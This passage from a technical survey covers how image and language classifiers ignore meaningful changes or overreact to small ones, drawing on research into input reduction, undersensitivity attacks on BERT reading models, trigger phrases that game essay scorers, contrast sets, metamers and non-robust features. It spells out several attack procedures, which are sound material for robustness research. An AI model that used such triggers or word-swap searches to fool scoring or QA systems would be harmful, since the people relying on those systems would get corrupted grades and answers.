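Their method, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others and repeats, stopping before the answer would change. (They estimated importance from gradients, which is faster than deleting each word in turn.)

According to one SQuAD paragraph, the Panthers practised at San Jose State's facility before the Super Bowl and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The table shows versions of a question about the Broncos. The model answered "Stanford University" to every version, with separate confidences for the first and last words of the answer.

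| Word deleted | Question that remains | First word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 90% | 89% |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 92% | 88% |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 91% | 88% |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 92% | 89% |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 94% | 90% |
| the | Where did practice Super? | 93% | 90% |
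| Where | did practice Super? | 40% | 50% |

The method first deletes "Broncos", the only word that distinguishes the two teams. Nobody could then answer the question, but the model's confidence barely changes until the method also deletes "Where".

Feng and colleagues then searched for the shortest inputs that left the model's answer unchanged. They cut SQuAD questions and questions about photographs to an average of 2.3 words each. They also tested SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and cut the hypotheses to an average of 1.5 words. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on the questions about photographs. One question, about what Nikola Tesla did with an investor's money, shrank to the single word "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 78% to 91%.

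People did much worse on the shortened inputs. For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had got right. People's F1 on the SQuAD questions fell from 80.6% to 31.7%, and their accuracy on the questions about photographs fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. On SNLI, the drop depended on how the two sentences were related. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% where the premise implied the hypothesis, from 76.2% to 60.6% for contradictions, and hardly at all for neutral pairs.

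Some of the shortened hypotheses may still have a right answer. In one example, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis shrinks from "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing". The model still predicts "contradiction", with 71% confidence. But the premise implies dancing, so the right answer has arguably changed from contradiction to entailment.

Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, because ordinary training does not train a model to give low confidence on meaningless inputs. Input reduction gave similar results on versions saved earlier in training, so longer training was not the cause. They then trained the models further to spread probability evenly over the possible answers on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, but reduced inputs for the other two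 tasks grew by less than one word. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not help.

### Dialogue models

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested both failures on programs that generate replies, mainly using technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. In "Should-Not-Change" tests, they paraphrased the user's message or added small errors. In "Should-Change" tests, they negated a verb or replaced a word with its antonym, for example changing "install" to "uninstall".

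Niu and Bansal scored each reply by comparing its technical verbs and nouns with those in the real reply to the original message. Machine-made paraphrases of the messages reduced one model's F1 for verbs from 5.94% to 4.25%. Negating the messages gave an F1 of 6.06%, not significantly different from the original score, although a reply to the opposite request should match the old reply less well. They concluded that the model ignored negation.

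This is weak evidence, because a score of 6% could not fall much further. The replies also seem to have changed. On Niu and Bansal's measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, replies before and after negation scored 0.69, about the same as the 0.71 for randomly swapping neighbouring words. The model probably reacted to the negation, but not in a way that reflected its meaning.

To make the models more sensitive, Niu and Bansal added a penalty to the training loss:

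max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

Here t is the real reply, s the original message, a the altered message and M a margin of 0.1. The penalty is zero once the reply is about 11% more probable after the original message than after the altered one. Further training with this penalty reduced the F1 for verbs on negated messages to 5.01%, as intended, and left it at 6.07% on normal ones. Later work that trains on synonyms and antonyms together uses the same idea.

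In their other task, two programs each have a private list and chat to find the one entry that is on both. They succeeded in 94% of games. When every word of the chat was replaced at random, they still succeeded in 82%, because each program could also propose an entry directly. When the names of people, schools and so on were kept and only the other words were replaced, they succeeded in 95%. Random words have no correct reply, so these results show only that the programs used nothing in the chat except the names.

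### A search for questions that should have lost their answer

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, avoided most of the ambiguity about unanswerable inputs by using datasets in which "no answer" is a valid label. SQuAD2.0 adds more than 43,000 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, and NewsQA has similar questions about news articles. If a change makes a question unanswerable, the correct label becomes "no answer", so a model that repeats its old answer is wrong.

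Their attack starts from a text t, a question q and the model's answer ŷ:

1. Replace one word of q with another of the same part of speech, or one name with another of the same kind. "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" might become "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" or "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?"
2. Try up to η randomly chosen replacements and calculate the probability of ŷ for each new question q′.
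3. If P(ŷ | t, q′) > P(ŷ | t, q) for any of them, stop and count the attack as successful.
4. Otherwise, keep the five questions with the highest probability, change another word in each, and continue for up to ρ rounds.

The search needs at most 5ρη runs of the model, or 7,680 with η = 256 and ρ = 6. The condition in step 3 is stricter than necessary, since a model can repeat its answer with slightly lower confidence and still be wrong. But it ensures that any confidence threshold that rejects the new question also rejects the original. For example, a version of BERT answered "Melbourne" when asked which city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of Australia. Replacing "Australia" with "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited" raised its confidence in "Melbourne" from 63% to 75%.

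Welbl and colleagues counted only questions the model answered. On SQuAD2.0, swapping ordinary words succeeded for over 60% of these with η = 32 and a single round, and for 95% with a larger search. Swapping names succeeded for 54.7% with η = 256 and ρ = 6. On NewsQA, where they used a smaller BERT, swapping names succeeded for 37.3%. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, did better than BERT on SQuAD2.0, at 34.5%.

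Some successful attacks are not real errors, because a random replacement can produce nonsense or leave the answer unchanged. Welbl and colleagues checked 100 successful attacks of each type by hand. They judged 84% of the name swaps valid, meaning that the new question made sense and needed a different answer or none. They judged 51% of the word swaps valid. Of the rest, 24% were incoherent, 15% still had the same answer and 10% were ungrammatical, as percentages of all the word swaps checked. If these shares hold in general, valid attacks succeeded on roughly 46% of questions with name swaps and 48% with word swaps, so the large gap in success rates between the two methods mostly disappears.

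They tried two defences that add altered questions, labelled "no answer", to the training data. Data augmentation picks the name swaps at random, while adversarial training searches for swaps that fool the current model. The table gives success rates for name swaps with η = 256.

| Dataset and training | Attack success | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
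| SQuAD2.0, ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| SQuAD2.0, data augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2% | 80.7% |
| SQuAD2.0, adversarial training | 28.3% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| NewsQA, ordinary | 37.3% | 53.1% | 61.6% |
| NewsQA, data augmentation | 20.8% | 53.6% | 62.1% |
| NewsQA, adversarial training | 29.1% | 50.4% | 67.1% |

Training on random swaps worked better than training on searched ones, possibly because adversarial training overfitted to the attacks found during training. On SQuAD2.0, augmentation left the overall F1 at 76.5% but lowered it by 5 points on answerable questions. It caused no loss on NewsQA. Augmentation also protected less well against larger searches, with the attack success rate on SQuAD2.0 rising from 4.5% at η = 32 to 18.9% at η = 256.

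The result on SQuAD2.0 may partly reflect models learning to answer "no answer" more often. That cannot explain the gains in a further experiment, where every question had an answer. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on texts that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number, and tested it on texts with several. Augmentation raised its F1 on numerical questions from 48.0% to 58.9%, so the model must have made more use of the question. It also raised F1 on Jia and Liang's distractors from 66.0% to 70.3%, although the training had not included any distractors.

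### Essay scorers with both failures

In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested three neural networks that score school essays, including a version of BERT. Any essay can be scored, and even a blank page gets zero, so removing an essay's meaning should lower its score rather than make it impossible to score.

Singla and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank the words of each essay by importance, then deleted the least important ones. With a quarter of the words deleted, the BERT scorer's agreement with human graders stayed at or above 95% of its original level. Deleting 40% of the words changed another scorer's grades by less than 1%. Shuffling the sentences changed the grades by 2% to 10%, and about half of the changes were increases. Adding the false claim that the world is flat to the start of one essay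 raised its grade by one point out of 30 with two of the scorers and did not change it with the third.

The same scorers were also too sensitive to a few added words. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised the grade of every essay on one topic by an average of half the grading scale. Adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97% of the grades on another. Most trigger phrases were less reliable. In the published results, three-word triggers meant to raise grades raised them on 41% to 100% of essays, depending on the scorer and the topic.

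Two experienced human graders compared altered essays with the originals. They agreed that the stripped and shuffled essays deserved lower grades, and that the trigger words should lower the grade only slightly.

Singla and colleagues explain the two failures separately. The scorers are overstable because they treat an essay as a bag of words and a small share of those words determines the grade, so deleting or reordering the others has little effect. They are oversensitive because some words appeared mostly in training essays with a particular grade, and the scorers learned to associate those words with that grade. Making such a scorer less sensitive to added words would not make its grade depend on the rest of the essay.

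### Using small edits to measure and reduce the failure

Automatic edits can leave the true label in doubt, so some researchers had people write them. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked specialists to make small changes to test examples that would usually change the correct answer. Given a test input x and a distance d, a contrast set is a sample from

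{ (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε }

where y′ is the true label of x′. This is the same kind of ball that defines robust error, but each point keeps its own true label instead of inheriting the label of x. In practice, the specialists judged the distance by eye. They worked without seeing the model's answers, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every example right, including the original.

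Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each example. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. On DROP, which requires arithmetic and counting over a paragraph, another model's F1 fell from 79.9% to 54.2%, with a consistency of 39.0%. The researchers also took the test themselves on four datasets, each answering only examples that someone else had written. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so the edited examples were not simply much harder.

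The smallest drop in accuracy does not always come with the fewest ignored changes of meaning, and one of the clearest examples of a model ignoring such changes involves grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs, while choosing at random between the two readings would give about 25%. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser relied on the verb and noun and almost always ignored the words after "with".

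If a model classifies a film review correctly but gets the contrast set's edited version wrong, it must have kept its original answer, because there are only two labels. The edited review is then an invariance example. On DROP, a model that fails on the edited version may instead have switched to a different wrong answer. Contrast sets can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because they test only the edits that someone wrote.

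In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used similar edits for training. They paid crowd workers to reverse the opinion in film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. If a review and its reversed copy both mention the film's genre, the genre no longer helps to predict the label, and the model has to learn from the words that differ.

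A recurrent network trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 79.3% on original test reviews and 55.7% on the reversed copies. Because there were only two labels, in at least 23.6% of the pairs it must have labelled the original correctly and then given the reversed copy the same label. Training on the reversed reviews alone produced the opposite gap, with 89.1% on reversed reviews and 62.5% on originals. Training on both gave 92.0% on reversed reviews and 81.7% on originals. BERT lost less accuracy than the recurrent network on the reversed film reviews, but on SNLI it lost more than 30 points when workers rewrote the premise to change the answer. Adding the rewritten pairs to its training data improved its results considerably.

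Workers spent about five minutes on each review, and the whole collection, including the SNLI pairs, cost $10,778. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argued that such minimal edits are also too simple. They had a language model rewrite reviews more loosely to express the opposite opinion, and in some settings training on these rewrites worked better than training on the hand-made edits.

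## 2018–2019: image classifiers that ignore what defines the class

Unlike changing a single word, changing a single pixel almost never changes the true label. To test whether image classifiers also ignore what defines a class, researchers therefore needed another way to get pairs of images that show different things but produce the same output. They either searched for them by gradient descent or built a network that can be run backwards, from output to input.

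### Feature adversaries

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, used the search. They started with two photographs, a source and a guide, and looked for a version of the source that produces the guide's activations (the values that a network computes at one of its layers). If φ(x) stands for the activations of x at the chosen layer, the search solves

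min over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(guide)‖² subject to ‖x − source‖∞ < 10/255

The limit keeps the change nearly invisible, so people still see the source. Sabour and colleagues called the results feature adversaries.

Researchers took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one photograph in each pair, the source, so that its activations in the last layer before the logits of a network called Caffenet resembled those of the other, the guide. Caffenet never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's, although the search had not used any labels. The altered images did not produce unusual activations. In 71% to 91% of pairs, depending on the network, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours, as measured by activations. On average, 54% of the altered images also fooled other networks, but those networks usually didn't give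 the guide's label.

A feature adversary is a sensitivity example because an invisible change to its source has altered the label. It is also an invariance example because it has almost the same activations as its guide, and usually the same label, even though the two photographs show different things.

### Pre-images

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, concentrated on the comparison with the guide. They distinguished three pre-images of an input x:

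- The layer pre-image contains every input with the same activations as x at a given layer.
- The logit pre-image contains every input with the same logits as x.
- The decision pre-image contains every input with the same predicted label as x.

Each set contains the one before it, because a network computes its logits from its activations and its label from its logits. No later layer can recover what an early layer discards. For example, if two inputs differ only in values that a ReLU sets to zero, their activations after the ReLU are identical.

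A classifier needs large pre-images because moving a dog to the left of the picture doesn't change the correct label. The failure occurs when the pre-image of x also contains images with a different true label. This is more serious in the logit pre-image than in the decision pre-image, because images with the same logits get the same probability for every class, so no confidence threshold can tell them apart.

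### A network that runs backwards

An ordinary network loses information at many layers, which makes it hard to compute which inputs produce a given output. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a classifier that loses no information until its last step. A typical step in such a network splits the values into two halves, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b + m(a), where m is a small ordinary network. Subtracting m(a) undoes the step, however complicated m is.

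The output z has as many numbers as the input. The first are the logits, z_s, one for each class. The rest, z_n, are not used in the prediction. For an ImageNet photograph of the usual size, z_s has 1,000 numbers and z_n has 149,528. This classifier misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet test images, somewhat more than the 24.7% for ResNet-50, a standard network.

Jacobsen and colleagues then built new images by a method they called metameric sampling. (In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same.) It has three steps:

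1. Run image A through the network and keep its logits, z_s.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its unused variables, z_n.
3. Join the two and run the network backwards, which gives the image F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The new image has exactly the same logits as A. It may not look natural, because z_s and z_n may depend on each other, so this combination may never occur in real data.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" used an invertible network to make new images that combined the logits of one image, A, with the remaining features of another, B. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the new images looked like B. The visible object changed completely while all 1,000 ImageNet logits stayed the same, so almost any object could go with almost any set of logits. Other researchers later systematically tested people on metamers, which are different images that produce the same response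 in a network.

The method also worked on a version of the two-spheres task, where Jacobsen and colleagues could move a point from one sphere to the other without changing the network's prediction. They then trained a second classifier on z_n alone, and it was not invariant in this direction. The information missing from the logits was still in the network, among the variables it did not use for its prediction.

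To check that the fault was not peculiar to invertible networks, they also attacked ResNet-152, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Using a gradient search like that of Sabour and colleagues, they adjusted one image's pixels until its logits matched those of another. Newer designs have the same weakness. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that very different images can have almost identical embeddings (the lists of numbers these models use to represent images). ImageBind, a model that handles several types of data, put such images in the same class. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) applies the same kind of search to medical images.

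### Why cross-entropy might be to blame

Jacobsen and colleagues traced the fault to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Their argument uses mutual information: I(y; z) is the number of bits by which knowing z reduces one's uncertainty about the label y. An invertible network loses nothing, so z_s and z_n together contain all the information that x has about the label. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

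I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is what z_n adds for someone who already knows z_s.

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It cannot fall below the uncertainty about y that remains once z_s is known. Training therefore raises I(y; z_s) until it equals I(y; x). The last term is then zero, and the network cannot lower the loss further by using anything in z_n.

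But z_n may still identify the label on its own. Suppose someone adds a dot to every training digit, and the dot's position gives the class. With ten equally common digits, the label contains 3.32 bits. The dot supplies all of them, and the digit's shape alone supplies nearly all of them. A network whose logits depend only on the dot has I(y; z_s) = 3.32 and I(y; z_n | z_s) = 0, and it can reduce its loss to almost zero. I(y; z_n) is still close to 3.32, because z_n contains the shape. If an attacker removes the dot, the logits contain no information about the digit.

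Something similar happens on ordinary MNIST, without planted dots. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a new classifier on the unused variables of their network, and it was more accurate than the network's own logits.

### A loss that empties the unused variables

Their remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier q, which tries to predict the label from z_n alone:

min over θ, max over ψ of E( −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n) )

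Here θ denotes the network's weights and ψ those of q. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. In the second, q is trained to predict the label from z_n, while the network is trained to make q fail. Because the network is invertible, it can't do this by destroying information, as an ordinary network could, so it has to move the label information out of z_n and into the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues also added a likelihood term that encourages z_s and z_n to be independent.

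They proved a theorem about what this achieves. Let D be the training distribution and D′ the distribution after an attacker has changed the inputs. The theorem assumes that

1. I(y; z_n) = 0 on D, because training has succeeded, and
2. I(y; z_n) on D′ is no larger than on D.

It concludes that I(y; z_s) = I(y; x) on D′, so the logits still contain all the label information that the changed inputs have.

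The proof follows from the chain rule. Mutual information is never negative, so the two assumptions imply that I(y; z_n) is zero on D′ as well. If z_n also adds nothing in combination with z_s, the last term of the chain rule is zero on D′, leaving only I(y; z_s). The condition about combinations matters because the label could depend on whether two bits differ, with one bit in z_s and the other in z_n. Neither bit would be informative alone, but together they would determine the label.

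A set of reading notes, *Adversarial Examples* (2019), objected that requiring z_n to contain no label information even after the attack is a strong constraint. An attacker can choose changes that break it. The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it is about information rather than accuracy. It is only that some rule can recover the label from the logits, and the network may use a different one.

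In practice, training did not meet the first assumption. After training with the new loss on MNIST, a classifier on z_n still got only 27.70% of the digits wrong, compared with 90% for guessing. By Fano's inequality, z_n must therefore contain at least 1.6 of the 3.32 bits of label information. The metamers did improve, however. With ordinary cross-entropy, changing z_n could turn any digit into any other without affecting the logits, whereas with the new loss it changed the digit's style but not which digit it was.

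### Removing a planted cue

To measure the effect on errors, Jacobsen and colleagues made two versions of a dataset, shiftMNIST. In the first, the position of a single added pixel indicates the class of each training image, and the test images don't have this pixel. In the second, each class of training digit has its own type of background texture, and the test images pair digits and textures at random. The table shows the error on the test images, where random guessing would give 90%.

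| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures randomized |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The first and last rows differ in both the network and the loss, and between them the error falls by 39 points for the pixel and 28 for the textures. The last two rows differ only in the loss, and between them the error falls by 22.36 points for the pixel and 13.72 for the textures. For textures, switching from the ResNet to the invertible network helped slightly more than the new loss did.

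The new loss therefore works, but the network still misclassifies a third of plain MNIST digits because one pixel is missing, so it depends heavily on that pixel. *Adversarial Examples* also pointed out that the evidence for the loss comes only from MNIST.

### Other losses and simple features

If the problem is that training stops rewarding new evidence once the loss is low, this should be visible in the gradients. With two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the logit in favour of the correct class. The magnitude of its slope is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.0067 at m = 5. Once a network has used one feature to reach m = 5, the example pushes it to learn any other feature only about 1/75 as strongly as at m = 0.

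*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its example, every member of a class has one feature and only some have a second. Both features identify the class, but the trained network is not confident about an input that has only the second.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general theory, which covers very wide networks whose output is nearly linear in their weights. In this theory, a feature is a direction in the training data with a certain strength. The main theorem is that when two features of unequal strength occur partly in the same examples, making the stronger one stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper lists both adversarial vulnerability and excessive invariance among the possible consequences.

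Its remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits, (λ/2)‖ŷ‖², where ŷ lists the logits for the training examples. In the linear theory, this removes the interaction between features. It also works on ordinary networks, so a remedy for ignored features does not require an invertible network.

One test used coloured MNIST digits, with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary cross-entropy and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%, and the highest expected accuracy was 75% because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour, but it also learned shape and was less confident when colour was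 the only cue. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test images to choose the size of the penalty.

The same penalty raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 30.1% to 67.7%, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it raised accuracy under attack from 14.3% to 24.9%. The attack was projected gradient descent, and a stronger one might succeed more often. If the gains are real, they are evidence that making a network use more features also makes it less sensitive.

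#### The fault without cross-entropy

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found the same neglect in classifiers trained with a different loss. They called a feature simple if a classifier can use it to separate the classes with few straight pieces. In their "linear" feature, one class has positive values and the other has negative ones, so one threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

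A network with one hidden layer provably learns to rely on a linear feature and almost ignores a 3-slab feature that predicts the label equally well. In d dimensions, the weights on the linear feature are larger by a factor of roughly √d. The proof is for the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side by a fixed margin, so the fault is not specific to cross-entropy. With both losses, however, a network gains little or nothing from further evidence once it fits its training data well.

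Their experiments included images with an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 picture. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other a 1 and a truck. The pictures alone were enough for 95.4% accuracy, but four standard networks used only the digits. Shuffling the pictures between images made essentially no difference to the logits, even when a truck replaced a car. In another experiment, a network relied on one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. Adversarial training and ensembles (groups of networks that average their predictions) did not make the networks use the complex features.

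Networks can neglect complex features even when those features are not redundant. Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature noisy, so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each 7-slab feature could predict 100%. Networks trained by gradient descent still used only the noisy feature and misclassified about 5% of the test examples. They fitted nearly all the training examples, apparently by memorizing the exceptions.

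Networks neglect complex features less in some other settings. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that networks still make some use of complex features when the simple ones are predictive only for certain subgroups. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, in which a complex feature is worth using only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the model. Their theory predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training data grows, and their experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark supported this. By the same reasoning, more data will not help if the shortcut is never wrong, because the complex feature then does not shorten the description of the labels.

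### What "causes" can mean

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* makes a causal claim, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. Any function that reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000 maps enormous sets of inputs to the same output, even if it classifies perfectly. The existence of such inputs, called metamers, therefore does not by itself show a flaw in the network. The evidence against the network is that its metamers show different objects.

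There is also a problem with treating the two failures as separate. Suppose that x* is a picture of a cat that the network labels "dog". Let x₁ be a cat and x₂ a dog, both of which it labels correctly. Then

- f(x*) ≠ f(x₁) and O(x*) = O(x₁), so x* is a sensitivity example for x₁, and
- f(x*) = f(x₂) and O(x*) ≠ O(x₂), so x* is an invariance example for x₂.

Without a limit on distance, every misclassified image is both a sensitivity failure and an invariance failure, so saying that one causes the other describes the same error twice. Jacobsen and colleagues made this point themselves. They replied, in effect, that the change of reference is useful because it lets researchers approach the same errors from the opposite direction, and that unrestricted adversarial examples are otherwise hard to define as anything more than test errors.

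The change of reference weakens their most striking demonstration. A metamer with the logits of A and the unused variables of B looks like B. Compared with B, its visible content has hardly changed but its logits have changed completely, which is what one would expect from an oversensitive network. The attack on ResNet-152 has the same ambiguity, because an ordinary feature adversary would give the same result. The attack does address the objection, also made in *Adversarial Examples*, that results for invertible networks may not apply to ordinary ones. Jacobsen and colleagues also cited earlier evidence that the two types learn similar representations.

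A limit on distance removes the ambiguity, since x* may be close to x₁ and far from x₂. The feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues are within 10/255 of their source, so by that standard they are sensitivity examples. But a norm ball can also be too large. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) used feature adversaries to attack a classifier that compares activations with those of training images. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, many of the altered MNIST digits looked ambiguous to people, so it was unclear whether the classifier was wrong.

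The causal claim makes more sense as a claim about mechanism. A network that ignores most of the evidence depends entirely on the rest, so an attacker only has to change the rest. In shiftMNIST, the network ignores the digit's shape, so removing one pixel is enough to change its answer. Shah and colleagues worked out the effect for data with one linear feature and many 5-slab features. A classifier that used all d features could withstand ℓ2 changes proportional to √d. Their trained networks used only the linear feature, and a change of constant size fooled them. The attack they computed used 99.6% of its perturbation budget on that feature.

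This is a convincing mechanism for data with planted features, but it cannot be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. Networks with random weights also have adversarial examples, though they have not learned to ignore anything. Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance also do not always rise and fall together. In later work on invariance examples inside a norm ball, Jacobsen and colleagues found that making a network less sensitive can make it more invariant. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) likewise treats shortcut learning as two processes, losing or underusing the features that define the class and strengthening the misleading ones.

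### Confident answers from 5% of the pixels

Experiments with planted cues show what networks can ignore, but real photographs have no labels marking which features matter. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied such photographs by deleting pixels, much as Feng and colleagues had deleted words. Their method masks the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least, then repeats this with the remaining pixels. For ImageNet, they used gradients to mask many pixels at once.

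Three standard networks trained on whole CIFAR-10 images were almost as accurate when given only a selected 5% of each image's pixels, about 51 of 1,024, with the rest replaced by the average value. One of them, ResNet18, scored 94.76%, compared with 95.17% on whole images. On average, the networks were slightly more confident than on whole images. With a random 5% of the pixels, accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. Four people who saw the selected pixels averaged 19.2%, while human accuracy on whole CIFAR-10 images is about 94%.

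Carter and colleagues used the term overinterpretation for cases where a network classifies an image confidently from pixels that mean nothing to people. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of only 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the image border or outside the object. They outlined the plate and the table behind it for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also classified confidently from meaningless pixels, so training for norm-ball robustness had not removed the problem.

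Most of these masked images, like many of the shortened text questions, have no true label, so they are not invariance examples. The network's unchanged predictions do not show how it would respond if the masked part contained a different object.

Carter and colleagues argued that the surviving pixels are genuine statistical patterns in the data rather than just a quirk of overconfident networks. New networks trained on only the selected 5% of pixels scored between 92.5% and 95.0% on test images reduced in the same way, while networks trained on a random 5% scored only 50% to 54%. Networks could also learn from pixels that a different type of network had selected.

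The conclusion may be too strong, because a network that had seen the whole image chose which pixels to keep. Their positions alone could therefore reveal its prediction. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one, which avoids leaking the correct answer when the prediction was wrong but can still leak the prediction. Consistent with this, a ResNet20 trained on selected pixels scored 92.49%, almost exactly the 92.52% of a ResNet20 on whole images. Randomly chosen pixels cannot leak a prediction this way, and accuracy with them was still 50% to 54%, far above guessing.

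The networks also relied on different pixels. One ResNet18 scored 94.8% on the pixels selected for it, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, scored 25.8% on them. An ensemble needed more pixels to reach the same confidence, because the pixels had to work for several such networks at once. Randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels, in both training and testing, also increased the number needed. It lowered the three networks' accuracy by between 1.0 and 2.6 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but raised it by between 5 and 6 points on images with blur, noise and other corruptions.

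## 2019–2026: predictive patterns that people do not use

Carter and colleagues argued that pixels meaningless to people can carry real information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues had already made a similar argument about adversarial perturbations in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They proposed that images contain faint patterns that predict the label on new images as well as training images. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything predictive, and an attacker fools a network by changing the patterns.

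### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is ρ-useful if E( y·f(x) ) ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so it correlates with the label.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful if E( min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ) ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where δ is any change that the threat model allows.
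- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful, but the second average is negative, so an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose two classes of CIFAR-10 images differ by a faint pattern. Each of the 3,072 values is 0.01 above its average in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 hides the difference. A single value reveals little, but adding all of them with the right signs identifies the class 99.7% of the time. Scaled as above, this sum is 0.94-useful. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can lower the average from 0.94 to −2.01.

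This explains why a trained network's weights have such a large sum relative to its typical score, which the linear account left unexplained. If the score adds up thousands of differences, each smaller than the attacker's allowance, the attacker can easily outweigh it.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes drawn from normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. If one direction has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, the weights are 1 and 40, and a typical score is 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Reducing the input by 0.2 along the second direction lowers the score by 8, to −3, which reverses the classification.

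In a slightly simplified version of this problem, adversarial training replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. With 1/λ = 0.01, the first weight barely changes and the second falls from 40 to about 6. The same attack then no longer reverses the typical answer. The classifier has become robust by making less use of a direction that was informative, so it also loses some accuracy.

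### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether real perturbations carry information about the class, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In the random-target version, this is any class at random. In the fixed-target version, it is always the next class on the list, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every horse gets "ship".
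3. Use projected gradient descent to find a change, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, that makes the network output the target.
4. Save the altered image with the target as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their true labels.

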